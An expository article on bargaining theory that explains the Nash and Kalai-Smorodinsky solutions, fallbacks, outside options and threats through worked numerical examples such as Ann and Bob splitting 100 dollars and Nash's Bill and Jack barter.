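# Choosing a compromise on a bargaining frontier: the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and balanced-weight solutions

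## What a bargaining problem consists of

Bargaining theory studies situations where two or more parties can all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to make. An employer and a union both lose from a long strike, yet they want different wages. Two countries can both gain from trade on many different terms. Many deals are better for both sides than no deal, but among the best of these, one side can do better only at the other's expense. Economists describe these situations with a few mathematical parts, then look for a defensible way to choose among the deals.

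In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) posed the problem in the form economists still use and proposed a rule for choosing the deal. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed another rule, which rests on a different set of principles and often leads to a different deal.

A small example contains all the parts of a bargaining problem. Ann and Bob can share 100 dollars if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Bob values money at face value, so 60 dollars are worth 60 to him. Ann values each further dollar a little less than the one before. For her, m dollars have a value of 10√m, so 25 dollars are worth 50, 50 dollars about 71, and 100 dollars 100.

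### Utility

The values 10√m and 60 are utilities. A utility is a number for how much a party values an outcome, and it needs a basis in what the party would choose. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found that basis in choices between gambles. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the method step by step. To apply it to Ann, someone first assigns utilities to two outcomes, say 0 to getting nothing and 100 to getting 100 dollars. They then offer her a choice between 25 dollars for certain and a lottery ticket that pays 100 dollars with some probability and otherwise nothing. She takes the ticket if that probability is high enough and the 25 dollars if it is low enough, and at some probability in between she does not care which she gets. For Ann that probability is one half, so 25 dollars has the same utility as the ticket, which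 is half of 100, or 50. She would need a 70 percent chance of the 100 dollars to give up 49 dollars, and a 90 percent chance to give up 81 dollars. The formula 10√m summarizes these choices.

Bob is risk-neutral, meaning he values a gamble at its average payout, so he would trade 25 dollars for a 25 percent chance of 100 dollars. Ann accepts 25 dollars in place of a gamble that pays 50 dollars on average, which makes her risk-averse.

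Utility is measured this way so that the utility of any gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The method requires reasonably orderly preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, and neither does someone who ranks an outcome between two others but would not swap it for any lottery over them.

The two numbers at the start of the procedure were a free choice, just as the freezing point of water can be labelled 0 degrees Celsius or 32 degrees Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and who finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has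 4. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences. In general, one can multiply all of a person's utilities by the same positive number and add the same constant to each without changing the choices they describe.

Two people can have identical preferences over the three cities, and over every lottery between them, even if one is delighted by Cardiff and the other finds it merely the least bad option. Utilities built from gambles don't measure that difference, so Ann and Bob may not be equally pleased when both end up with a utility of 60. The two numbers match because both scales happen to run from 0 to 100.

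### The feasible set and its frontier

Each split of the money gives one pair of utilities, x for Ann and y for Bob, and so one point on a graph. If Ann gets m dollars, her utility is x = 10√m. Squaring both sides and dividing by 100 gives m = x²/100. Bob gets the remaining 100 − m dollars at face value, so

y = 100 − x²/100.

This curve runs from (0, 100), where Bob takes everything, through (50, 75), where Ann has 25 dollars, to (100, 0), where Ann takes everything. It is the frontier, the efficient edge of what the two can reach, where neither can gain unless the other loses.

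The curve bends outward, away from the origin. It is almost flat at the top because Ann's first dollars add a lot to her utility and cost Bob only their face value. When Ann has 1 dollar, one more unit of utility for her costs Bob about 20 cents. When she has 81 dollars, it costs him about 1.80 dollars. In general the cost is x/50 dollars, where x is Ann's utility, so it rises steadily as she gets more.

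If Ann and Bob toss a coin for the whole 100 dollars, each has a utility of 50, the average of 100 and 0. Gambles with other odds give the other points on the straight line between (0, 100) and (100, 0). Because the frontier bends outward, it lies above this line everywhere between its two ends, by as much as 25 units in the middle. If Ann instead takes 30 dollars and Bob takes 70, her utility is about 54.8 and his is 70, so both prefer this to the coin toss.

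The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties can reach together. For Ann and Bob, it is the frontier and everything beneath it, down to zero for each. Points beneath the frontier represent wasteful deals, such as the coin toss or a split in which Ann and Bob throw away 10 dollars.

Lotteries belong in the feasible set because the parties could agree to one, and in many problems they greatly enlarge it. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack own nine objects, such as a book and a ball, and have no money to trade with. There are 512 ways to divide the objects, so without lotteries the graph would have at most 512 separate dots. Bill and Jack can reach any point on the line between two dots by agreeing to a lottery between those two divisions. Including every lottery produces a solid polygon, which is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points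 stays inside it. Because parties can agree to lotteries, Nash assumed that the feasible set is convex in every bargaining problem.

The assumption is reasonable for many but not all negotiations. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) considers cases in which the parties cannot randomise or are not allowed to, so the gaps between the dots remain. Ann and Bob do not have this problem, because money can be divided finely and their frontier already bends outward.

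### Fallback, gain and ideal point

The fallback is the pair of utilities that the parties get if they do not agree. For Ann and Bob it is (0, 0). Much of the literature calls it the disagreement point or the threat point. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that any single party can bring about the fallback by refusing, while every other point on the graph needs everyone's consent. So no one has reason to sign a deal that leaves them worse off than the fallback.

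*Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2025) defines a bargaining problem as just a feasible set and a fallback, with the condition that at least one feasible point is better than the fallback for both parties. Identifying these two parts in a real negotiation is harder than the definition suggests.

A party's gain is its utility at an agreement minus its utility at the fallback. Ann's and Bob's gains equal their utilities only because the example starts them both from zero for convenience. Bill's five objects are worth 12 to him before trading, and Jack's four are worth 6 to Jack. Under the exchange that Nash's rule selects, Bill gives Jack everything except a box, and Jack gives Bill everything except a hat. Bill then holds goods worth 24 to him and Jack holds goods worth 11 to Jack, so their gains are 12 and 5. Using gains also removes the arbitrary zero of each utility scale, though not its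 arbitrary unit. If Bob counted his 500 dollars of savings in his utility, his fallback and his utility from any deal would both rise by 500, so his gain would not change.

The ideal point combines each party's highest feasible utility, given that no other party falls below its fallback. Ann's best case is to get all 100 dollars, which gives her a utility of 100, and the same is true for Bob, so the ideal point is (100, 100). Reaching it would take 200 dollars. The fallback condition matters as soon as someone has an alternative. If Bob could get 40 dollars elsewhere, he would refuse any split that left him with less, so Ann could get at most 60 dollars, and her highest utility would drop from 100 to about 77.5.

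### Solutions and axioms

In bargaining theory, a solution is a rule that picks one point for every bargaining problem. "Ann gets 40 dollars" answers a single problem, but a solution must also give an answer for Bill and Jack, and for a wage negotiation that nobody has held yet. This generality makes it possible to argue for or against a rule, because one that looks fine for Ann and Bob may give absurd results in other problems.

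Such a rule can be understood in two ways. Nash meant his to describe what two bargainers should each expect to get if they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Others use a rule to recommend an outcome, as an arbitrator might. Kıbrıs notes that a rule of the first kind can be tested against evidence from real negotiations, whereas a recommendation has to be one that the parties would find desirable.

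Theorists judge rules by their axioms. In this field, an axiom is a property that a rule may or may not have, rather than a self-evident truth, and people can dispute whether it is a good one. The least disputed axiom is efficiency, which requires the rule to always pick a point on the frontier. This excludes throwing money away, and it excludes the coin toss for 100 dollars, since the split of 30 and 70 is better for both people.

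Efficiency alone doesn't narrow the choice much. Every split that hands out the full 100 dollars is efficient, and there are 10,001 such splits in whole cents. Moving from one to another always helps one person and hurts the other. Even a rule that always gives Ann everything is efficient in this example.

So theorists add further axioms. Symmetry requires equal utilities when the problem looks the same from both sides. Scale invariance requires that the agreement stay the same when the zero or unit of someone's utility changes. Nash's rule and the rule of Kalai and Smorodinsky satisfy both, along with efficiency, and as Peitler observes, they differ only in a fourth axiom. The three shared axioms do not determine the split between Ann and Bob. Symmetry does not apply to their problem, because Ann can have 50 while Bob has 75 but cannot have 75 while he has 50.

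### Four candidates for Ann and Bob

Four points on the frontier are obvious candidates. The Nash point maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky point gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The largest-sum point maximizes the total of the two utilities. The fourth point divides the money equally.

| Point | Ann's dollars | Bob's dollars | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
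|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 25.00 | 75.00 | 50.00 | 75.00 |
| Nash | 33.33 | 66.67 | 57.74 | 66.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 38.20 | 61.80 | 61.80 | 61.80 |
| Equal money | 50.00 | 50.00 | 70.71 | 50.00 |

All four splits in the table are efficient, but Ann's share doubles from the top row to the bottom. Kıbrıs gets the table's two middle figures in a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, where the candidate's utility is the square root of the tariff rate. Nash's rule sets the tariff at one third of its maximum, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule sets it at 0.38 of the maximum.

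The candidates' splits differ because the frontier bends. If Ann valued money at face value as Bob does, the frontier would be a straight line, and both the Nash point and the Kalai-Smorodinsky point would give each of them 50 dollars. Every split would then have the same total utility, so the largest-sum rule would not single one out. Ann's share falls below half under three of the four candidates because she dislikes risk. Many people will find it uncomfortable that the more cautious party gets less money.

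The point with the largest sum of utilities depends on the arbitrary units in which utility is measured. If Ann's scale ran from 0 to 200, her utility would be 20√m and her preferences would be unchanged, but the largest sum would require giving her all 100 dollars. Anyone who wants to add up utilities therefore needs a separate reason for choosing those units.

Dividing the money equally has a different problem. A bargaining problem contains only utilities, not dollars, and a solution in the sense defined above must give the same answer for any two negotiations with the same feasible set and fallback, however different they are in substance. Equal division of the money does not meet this condition, because a negotiation over something other than money could produce the same curve. Kıbrıs reports that critics object to the whole approach on these grounds, since it ignores facts about who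 gets what, which are often what people argue about.

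## Fixing the frontier and the fallback

People have to draw the graph before they can apply a rule to a real negotiation, and a mistake in it can change the agreement more than switching rules would. In Ann and Bob's case, switching from Nash's rule to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule shifted about 5 dollars between them. Changing the fallback can shift three times as much.

### From a list of options to a frontier

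Suppose Ann and Bob run a small business and are choosing one of four new offices. They first list every option, including any that one of them would refuse. Each then scores the options using gambles, as Ann did with the money. Both like staying in the old office least, so they each score it 0, and each scores their own favourite 100.

| Office | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 100 | 10 |
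| Station | 70 | 60 |
| Park | 40 | 70 |
| Suburb | 10 | 100 |

Allowing lotteries makes the park inefficient, even though none of the four offices is worse than another for both people. A coin toss between the station and the suburb gives Ann 40 on average, the same as the park, and gives Bob 80 instead of 70. The park therefore lies below the frontier, which runs in straight lines from the harbour to the station and from the station to the suburb.

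The last step is to score the fallback on the same scales. If Ann and Bob stay in the old office when they can't agree, the fallback is (0, 0). But if Bob would work from home instead, which he scores at 20, he would refuse the harbour. The best Ann could then get is a lottery with an 80 percent chance of the harbour and a 20 percent chance of the station, which is worth 20 to Bob and 94 to her.

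Two people can score four offices in an afternoon, but Kıbrıs points out that the scores for tariff talks between the European Union and a candidate country would have to come from an empirical study of what each tariff is worth to each side.

### What happens without a deal

The fallback is usually the hardest part to settle. To keep the arithmetic simple, let Ann and Bob split 100 dollars again, but let Ann value money at face value, as Bob does. The frontier is then a straight line, and the Nash point, the Kalai-Smorodinsky point and the equal-gains point all share the surplus over the fallback equally. If the fallback is worth a to Ann and b to Bob, the surplus is 100 − a − b, and

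Ann's share = a + (100 − a − b)/2 = 50 + (a − b)/2.

Only the difference between the two fallbacks affects the split. Ann gains 50 cents for each dollar added to her fallback or taken from Bob's.

| If they don't agree | Ann's fallback | Bob's fallback | Ann's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gets anything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Ann has an income of 10 while they talk | 10 | 0 | 55 | 45 |
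| Ann takes an outside offer of 30 (offer as fallback) | 30 | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| Ann takes an outside offer of 30 (offer as floor) | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| They go to court | 45 | 25 | 60 | 40 |
| Bob carries out a threat | −20 | −5 | 42.50 | 57.50 |

The status quo is the natural fallback when failing to agree would leave everything as it was. If the accession talks collapse, the candidate country keeps its present tariff and stays outside the Union. For cases with no natural fallback, *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) showed that extended versions of Nash's axioms determine a reference point together with the agreement.

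Talks can fail in several ways, however, and the status quo describes only some of them. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) distinguish three in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*: the talks may drag on for ever, an outside event may end them, or one party may leave to take its best alternative.

In a strike, both sides are under pressure because they lose income each day. Binmore and colleagues therefore set the fallback at what each side receives while the strike lasts. If Ann and Bob are bargaining over 100 dollars a day, and Ann draws 10 dollars a day in strike pay while Bob earns nothing, Ann ends up with 55 dollars a day.

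An outside event might be a rival who buys the firm that the parties were negotiating over. Binmore and colleagues give a formula that covers both this risk and the cost of waiting. If offers follow each other quickly, a party's fallback approaches

λb/(λ + ρ),

where λ is the rate at which outside events end the talks, b is what the party gets afterwards, and ρ is its discount rate, meaning how fast a payment loses value for that party as it waits. Talks that never end count as 0. Suppose Ann would get 40 dollars after a breakdown and Bob nothing, and both discount at 10 percent a month. If talks also break down at a rate of 10 percent a month, Ann's fallback is 20 and she gets 60 dollars. If a breakdown is almost impossible, her fallback is close to 0 and she gets about 50. If it is very likely to come soon, her fallback is close to 40 and she gets about 70.

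### Outside offers

Suppose a third person offers Ann 30 dollars, which she can accept only by giving up on Bob. Without the offer she would get 50 dollars from Bob, so she would lose 20 dollars by leaving. Bob knows this and can ignore her threat to go. Economists who model wage negotiations have nonetheless commonly treated such an offer as the fallback, which would give Ann 65 dollars.

Under the outside-option principle, an offer that a party can take only by leaving sets a floor under its share and has no other effect. Ann's offer of 30 dollars is less than the 50 she gets anyway, so the split stays at 50/50. If her offer is 60, she would leave for anything less, so Bob has to give her 60 and keeps 40. Treating the 60 dollars as her fallback would give her 80, but Bob has no reason to pay that much when 60 is enough to keep her. If both parties have outside offers above 50, they don't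 make a deal.

The 30 dollars are therefore part of Ann's fallback if she collects them while she negotiates, but a floor if she has to stop negotiating to get them.

Some evidence supports the principle. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested it against the older practice of using the offer as the fallback, and the principle predicted the deals better. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) derived a similar result from axioms for groups in which some members could leave together. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol share 120 dollars, each has a fallback of 0, and Ann and Bob could get 70 by themselves. An equal split already gives the pair 80, so their alternative changes nothing. If they could get 100 by themselves, Carol has to leave them 100, and the split becomes 50, 50 and 20.

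The principle holds when a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, because the other side then always has a last chance to improve it. Shaked found that if parties can leave as soon as the other side refuses, as in quick deals over the telephone, there are several equilibria, and in some of them the threat to leave works. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions from another bargaining model. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein call this worrying. They also exclude questions about what agreement is just or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. So the principle is a good default for predicting a deal, but an arbitrator who thinks Ann's other offer should count for more needs a different argument.

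### Fights and threats

Sometimes the alternative to a deal is a fight. Suppose Ann and Bob would go to court over the 100 dollars, Ann has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and each would pay 15 dollars in legal costs. Ann's expected result is 60 − 15 = 45 dollars and Bob's is 40 − 15 = 25, so they settle at 60/40. With equal costs the settlement matches the odds, which is why some people use winning odds as a measure of power. Unequal costs move the settlement away from the odds. If the case would cost Ann 25 dollars and Bob only 5, both fallbacks are 35 and they settle at 50/50.

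A party can also create a bad fallback on purpose. Bob might threaten to do something that costs Ann 20 dollars and himself 5 if she refuses his terms. The fallback becomes (−20, −5), the surplus over it is 125 dollars, and Ann's share falls from 50 to −20 + 62.50 = 42.50. Bob gains 7.50 without carrying out the threat. The threat works because carrying it out would hurt Ann more than it would hurt Bob.

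Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, made the fallback part of the game. Each party first commits to a threat, and then both simultaneously demand a utility. If the demands are compatible, both get what they demanded, and if not, they carry out the threats. The second stage alone has many equilibria. If Ann and Bob are dividing 100 dollars and Bob demands 70, Ann does best to demand 30, and if he demands 40, she does best to demand 60. So Nash added a little uncertainty about how much there is to share, which makes every greedier demand riskier. As this uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria in which agreement remains possible approach the Nash point.

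In the first stage the parties' interests are exactly opposed, because any threat that moves the agreement in Bob's favour moves it against Ann. Nash proved that an equilibrium in threats always exists and that all such equilibria lead to the same agreement.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates this with two hot dog vendors. A beach has 200 customers a day and an airport has 80. The first vendor earns 3 dollars per customer and the second earns 1 dollar, and if they go to the same place they share the customers equally. Their combined earnings are highest, at 680 dollars, when the first works the beach and the second works the airport. Each vendor's best threat is to go to the beach, and if both did so they would earn 300 and 100 dollars. If they can pay each other, they cooperate and split the extra 280 dollars equally, ending up with 440 and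 240. To reach this split, the first vendor works the beach and pays the second 160 dollars to work the airport.

All of this requires threats that the parties cannot take back. In the Nobel seminar *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Harsanyi defined cooperative games as those in which players can make both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Carrying out Bob's threat would cost him 5 dollars, so he would prefer not to do it once the talks have failed. Unless he has committed himself in advance, Ann can treat the threat as a bluff. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

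### Making threats pay less

A rule that accepts threats as fallbacks rewards people for finding new ways to hurt each other. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions* gives the example of an option that its owner doesn't care about but that the other party would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid. Under such a rule, having the option is worth 500 dollars to its owner.

Diffractor proposes using a correlated equilibrium as the fallback. This is a joint plan, possibly based on a shared random signal, that neither party would gain by abandoning alone. Bob's threat would no longer affect the split, which would return to 50/50, because he does better by not carrying the threat out. The vendors' deal would stay the same, since each would go to the beach anyway.

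Diffractor admits two gaps in the proposal. A game usually has many correlated equilibria, with no agreed way to choose among them, and with more than two parties it is unclear what a subgroup could get alone. One reader objected that someone who can choose a policy in advance may well choose to carry out the threat, which makes it real. Another suggestion was to use whatever happens when talks fail as the fallback, but when an agreement prevents a fight, people seldom observe how the fight would have gone.

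The choice of rule also affects how much the parties invest in their threats. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, modelled two sides that claim the same land. Each side first divides its resources between productive work and guns, which improve its odds in a fight. The two sides then divide the land by a rule known in advance. If they are identical, each gets half the land under any of the rules, so the guns are wasted. The sides arm most heavily under equal gains, less under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and least under equal sacrifice, which makes both sides fall equally short of their best feasible utility. Equal sacrifice uses the fallback only indirectly, through its effect on those best feasible utilities.

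This ranking depends on the bend in the frontier, which comes from diminishing returns to land. On Ann and Bob's straight-line frontier, all three rules give the same split. The ranking can also fail when the sides are very unequal. A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, adds that Nash's rule always leads to some arming, whereas equal gains or equal sacrifice can support complete disarmament if the gains from trade are large.

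An arbitrator can therefore have a practical reason to ignore even credible threats. But someone who only wants to predict the agreement needs to take into account any threat the other side believes.

### Leaving out lotteries

Suppose an arbitrator has to give a painting to either Ann or Bob. Without lotteries, the only possible pairs of utilities are (100, 0) and (0, 100). The product of the gains is 0 in both, so Nash's rule can't choose between them, and neither outcome treats Ann and Bob alike. A coin toss gives each an expected utility of 50.

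Ruling out lotteries can eliminate every deal that benefits both sides. If the hot dog vendors can't pay each other, every arrangement without a lottery leaves at least one of them no better off than if both worked the beach. But if they toss a coin each morning to decide who gets the beach, they average 420 and 140 dollars instead of 300 and 100.

Peitler objects to the coin toss for the painting. Under expected utility theory, an arbitrator too must value the toss at the average of its two results. That average can't be higher than both, so an arbitrator who strictly prefers the toss to either result violates the theory. The usual reply, which goes back to the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, is that fairness depends on people's chances as well as their outcomes, and that expected utility is the wrong standard for a decision on behalf of several people.

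Peitler answers that the toss appeals to people for other reasons. It breaks ties, it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, and people like to see that they had an equal chance. We can set these reasons aside by imagining an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret, and it is much harder to say what that toss adds. The dispute matters less in practice than it seems, because Peitler accepts that a rational arbitrator can strictly prefer a public toss if the parties care about the procedure. The objection also doesn't apply to Nash's own reading of the rule as a prediction, since two bargainers who agree to toss a coin need not have the preferences of one consistent person.

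### One issue or the whole relationship

Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about where their office should be and when it should open. Getting her way on the location adds 80 to Ann's utility, and getting her way on the hours adds 20. For Bob the numbers are reversed. If they bargain over the location alone, Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both prescribe a coin toss, because both rules are scale invariant and Ann's stronger preference therefore has no effect. The same happens with the hours, so each ends up with 50 on average. If they bargain over both issues together, Ann chooses the location, Bob chooses the hours, and each gets 80.

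Nash's example of Bill and Jack is more extreme. Neither would give up any object for nothing, so if they bargained over each object separately, they would trade none of them. All their gains come from trading several at once.

Widening the negotiation also changes the fallback. If Ann and Bob can't agree on the opening hours, they keep the old ones, but if they can't agree on anything, they may have to close the business.

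### Trusting the reported utilities

In the original example, Nash's rule gives Ann 33.33 dollars, but she gets 50 if she claims to value money at face value and the arbitrator believes her. Kıbrıs finds that in the tariff example each side does better by acting less risk-averse, whatever the other side reports. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian proved in 1979 that, under Nash's rule, each party's best strategy is to claim the lowest risk aversion compatible with what everyone knows about its preferences. When the parties are dividing a single good such as money, an arbitrator who relies on their reports will therefore split it equally.

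The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule creates the same temptation to lie, since Ann would get 50 dollars instead of 38.20 by doing so. Kıbrıs notes that if the parties can also lie about which goods they want, no single lie is best against everything the other side might report. An arbitrator can discourage lying by offering real gambles instead of asking about hypothetical ones.

Parties can exaggerate their fallbacks too. If the arbitrator treats outside offers as fallbacks, Ann gains 50 cents for every dollar she adds to her offer. If the arbitrator treats them as floors, she gains nothing by inventing an offer of less than 50 dollars, and the arbitrator can ask to see a larger one in writing.

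## Finding the Nash point

If a and b are Ann's and Bob's utilities at the fallback, Nash's rule picks the feasible point (x, y) that maximizes the product of their gains,

(x − a)(y − b),

counting only points where neither does worse than the fallback. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, picture the product as the area of a rectangle with one corner at the fallback and the opposite corner at the agreement. Long, thin rectangles have small areas, so a deal that leaves one party with almost nothing scores badly even if the other does very well.

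In the running example the fallback is (0, 0) and the frontier is y = 100 − x²/100, so the product is

x(100 − x²/100) = 100x − x³/100.

The slope of the product is 100 − 3x²/100. The product peaks where the slope is zero, at x² = 10,000/3, which gives x = 57.74 and y = 66.67. Ann gets 33.33 dollars and Bob gets 66.67. The product is about 3,849 at this point and changes little nearby. At the Kalai-Smorodinsky point it is 3,820, less than 1 percent lower, although Ann gets almost 5 dollars more. Anyone who searches for the Nash point by trial and error therefore needs to compute the products precisely.

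The same calculation works for other attitudes to risk and other fallbacks. If Ann's utility is proportional to m^r, where r is 1 or less, she gets r/(1 + r) of the money. The square root (r = 1/2) gives her a third, and a fourth root (r = 1/4) gives her a fifth. With the square root, if Bob had an income of 40 dollars while they talked, the product would be x(60 − x²/100), and Ann would get 20 dollars, a third of the remaining 60.

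Exactly one point always has the largest product of gains. If two points tied for it, a coin toss between them would give expected gains with a larger product. For example, gains of (20, 45) and (45, 20) both have a product of 900, but a coin toss between them gives expected gains of (32.5, 32.5), with a product of about 1,056.

### Four axioms

Nash began with four conditions that a solution should meet: efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. He then showed that only maximizing the product of the gains meets all four. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing options other than the chosen one does not change the choice.

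Nash derived efficiency from each party's wish to do as well as possible, and took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. He defended independence with a thought experiment. If Ann and Bob would settle on a certain deal when many others are possible, they should be willing to promise each other not to pursue some of those others, and the promise shouldn't change the deal. Critics object that one side's bargaining strength may have come from the options they gave up.

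The product rule satisfies the axioms. If both gains can rise, so can the product. If the problem is symmetric, the mirror image of the Nash point has the same product, and only one point has the largest product, so the two are the same point. Doubling Ann's utilities doubles every product, so their order does not change. A point with the largest product in a set also has the largest product in any subset that contains it.

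### Why only this rule satisfies them

Any bargaining problem can be rescaled so that the fallback becomes (0, 0) and the Nash point becomes (1, 1). For Ann and Bob, this means dividing her utilities by 57.74 and his by 66.67. In the new utilities X and Y, the frontier is Y = 1.5 − X²/2. By scale invariance, any rule that satisfies the four axioms picks the same agreement after rescaling.

Next, show that no feasible point has X + Y greater than 2. Ann and Bob's frontier has X + Y = 2 − (X − 1)²/2, which is never above 2. For the general case, suppose that some feasible point (p, q) had a larger sum. The feasible set is convex, so it would contain the whole straight line from (1, 1) to (p, q). A fraction t of the way along that line, the product is

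1 + t(p + q − 2) + t²(p − 1)(q − 1).

When t is small, the last term is negligible and the middle one is positive, so the product exceeds 1. This is impossible, because (1, 1) has the largest product. For example, the point a tenth of the way from (1, 1) to (3, 0) is (1.2, 0.9), which has a product of 1.08.

So the feasible set fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). We can treat this triangle as a bargaining problem with the same fallback. It is symmetric, so the rule must give a point where X = Y, and (1, 1) is the only efficient one.

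Finally, we remove every point of the triangle that was not feasible in the original problem. The point (1, 1) remains, so by independence the rule still picks it. Changing the scales back turns (1, 1) into the Nash point, which completes the proof. Nash used a large square with one side on the line X + Y = 2 instead of a triangle, because his feasible sets could include points where someone does worse than the fallback.

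The theorem needs all four axioms, because for each one there is another rule that violates only that axiom. Always leaving the parties at the fallback violates only efficiency, and always giving Ann her best feasible deal violates only symmetry. Maximizing the sum of the gains, and choosing the most equal gains when there is a tie, violates only scale invariance. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule violates only independence.

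### The tangent test

The line X + Y = 2 touches the feasible set at (1, 1), halfway between the points where the line meets the axes. Returning to the original scales stretches the graph, but a midpoint remains a midpoint. We can therefore test a proposed agreement by drawing the tangent to the frontier at that point. If the agreement lies halfway between the points where the tangent meets the horizontal and vertical lines through the fallback, it is the Nash point.

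At x = 57.74, Ann and Bob's frontier has a slope of −1.155. The tangent there meets the axes at 115.47 for Ann and 133.33 for Bob, twice their utilities, so the point is the midpoint of the tangent between the axes and therefore the Nash point. If they divide the money equally, they reach (70.71, 50), where the slope is −1.414 and the tangent's midpoint is (53.03, 75). This midpoint gives Ann less than equal division does, so the Nash point must also give her less. At a corner of the frontier, many lines touch the feasible set without cutting through it, and the corner is the Nash point if it is the midpoint of any one of them between the axes.

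The same test works without a graph. Since the Nash point is (1, 1) on the new scales, X − 1 is the proportional change in Ann's gain when the parties move away from it, and Y − 1 is the proportional change in Bob's. The two changes never add to more than zero. Raising Ann's share from 33.33 to 50 dollars increases her gain by 22.5 percent and cuts Bob's by 25 percent. Lowering it to 25 dollars cuts her gain by 13.4 percent and increases his by 12.5 percent. The Nash point is the only point that passes this test against every alternative. Engineers who divide bandwidth or time traffic signals use the same criterion under the name proportional fairness, as Chen and Hooker note. They warn that an unfair fallback can still produce an unfair result, since the percentages are based on gains over the fallback.

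### Who risks more by holding out

The percentages also measure how much risk each party can afford to take. Suppose Ann proposes splitting the money equally, and Bob proposes giving her 25 dollars. Ann can accept Bob's proposal and have a utility of 50, or she can hold out for 70.71 and risk ending up with nothing if the talks collapse. Holding out is worthwhile if the chance of a collapse is below

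(70.71 − 50)/70.71 = 29.3 percent.

Bob would get 50 under Ann's proposal and 75 under his own, so he can tolerate up to a 33.3 percent risk of ending with no agreement. If both know this, Ann is more likely to back down.

In general, let Ann's proposal give her a gain of x₁ and Bob a gain of y₁, and let Bob's proposal give them x₂ and y₂. Ann can tolerate a risk of up to 1 − x₂/x₁, and Bob can tolerate up to 1 − y₁/y₂. Her limit is lower than his exactly when x₁y₁ < x₂y₂, so the party that can tolerate less risk is the one whose proposal has the smaller product of gains.

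Suppose Ann now asks for 38.20 dollars instead of 50. Her proposal has a product of 3,820, against 3,750 for Bob's. Her limit is 19.1 percent and his is 17.6 percent, so Bob concedes next. If each concession produces a proposal with a larger product than the other side's, and the concessions do not become negligibly small too early, the two end up at 33.33 dollars for Ann. She gets less than half because her caution makes holding out less attractive to her.

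This argument assumes that the party with the lower limit gives way, which is plausible but doesn't follow from rationality alone. In a more complete model, the parties take turns making offers, with a small chance that the talks break down after each refusal. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash point (summarized in Treutlein, 2023, *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*).

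### Bill and Jack's barter

In Nash's example of Bill and Jack, only a few of the 512 ways to divide the objects matter. To find them, we rank the objects by the ratio of Bill's value to Jack's, highest first. We then give Bill the first object and Jack the rest, then Bill the first two, and so on down the list. Each row below gives the result when Bill holds that object and all those above it.

| Object | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Product |
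|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 10 | 1 | −2 | 9 | – |
| Toy | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Box | 4 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Knife | 6 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Ball | 2 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Whip | 2 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| Bat | 2 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Hat | 2 | 2 | 20 | −2 | – |
| Book | 2 | 4 | 22 | −6 | – |

The largest product is 60, when Bill has the pen, toy, box and knife. A lottery between two rows can sometimes do better than any single row, but not here, because moving to either neighbouring row would lower one person's gain by a larger percentage than it would raise the other's. Moving one row down would raise Bill's gain by 17 percent and reduce Jack's by 20 percent. Moving one row up would raise Jack's gain by 40 percent and reduce Bill's by 50 percent.

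In this trade, Bill gives Jack the ball even though it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. Helmedag (2018), in *Barter, efficiency, and money prices*, calls Nash's outcome inefficient for this reason. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4, for a total of 18 instead of 17. But Jack would be worse off, so neither trade is better for both people. The total would matter only if Bill could compensate Jack, and they have nothing else to trade. It also means little because their utility units are arbitrary.

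Helmedag also observes that Bill and Jack would never reach this trade through a series of one-for-one swaps that each benefit both of them. Jack values each of his objects at least as much as the ball, so he would accept the ball only as part of a package.

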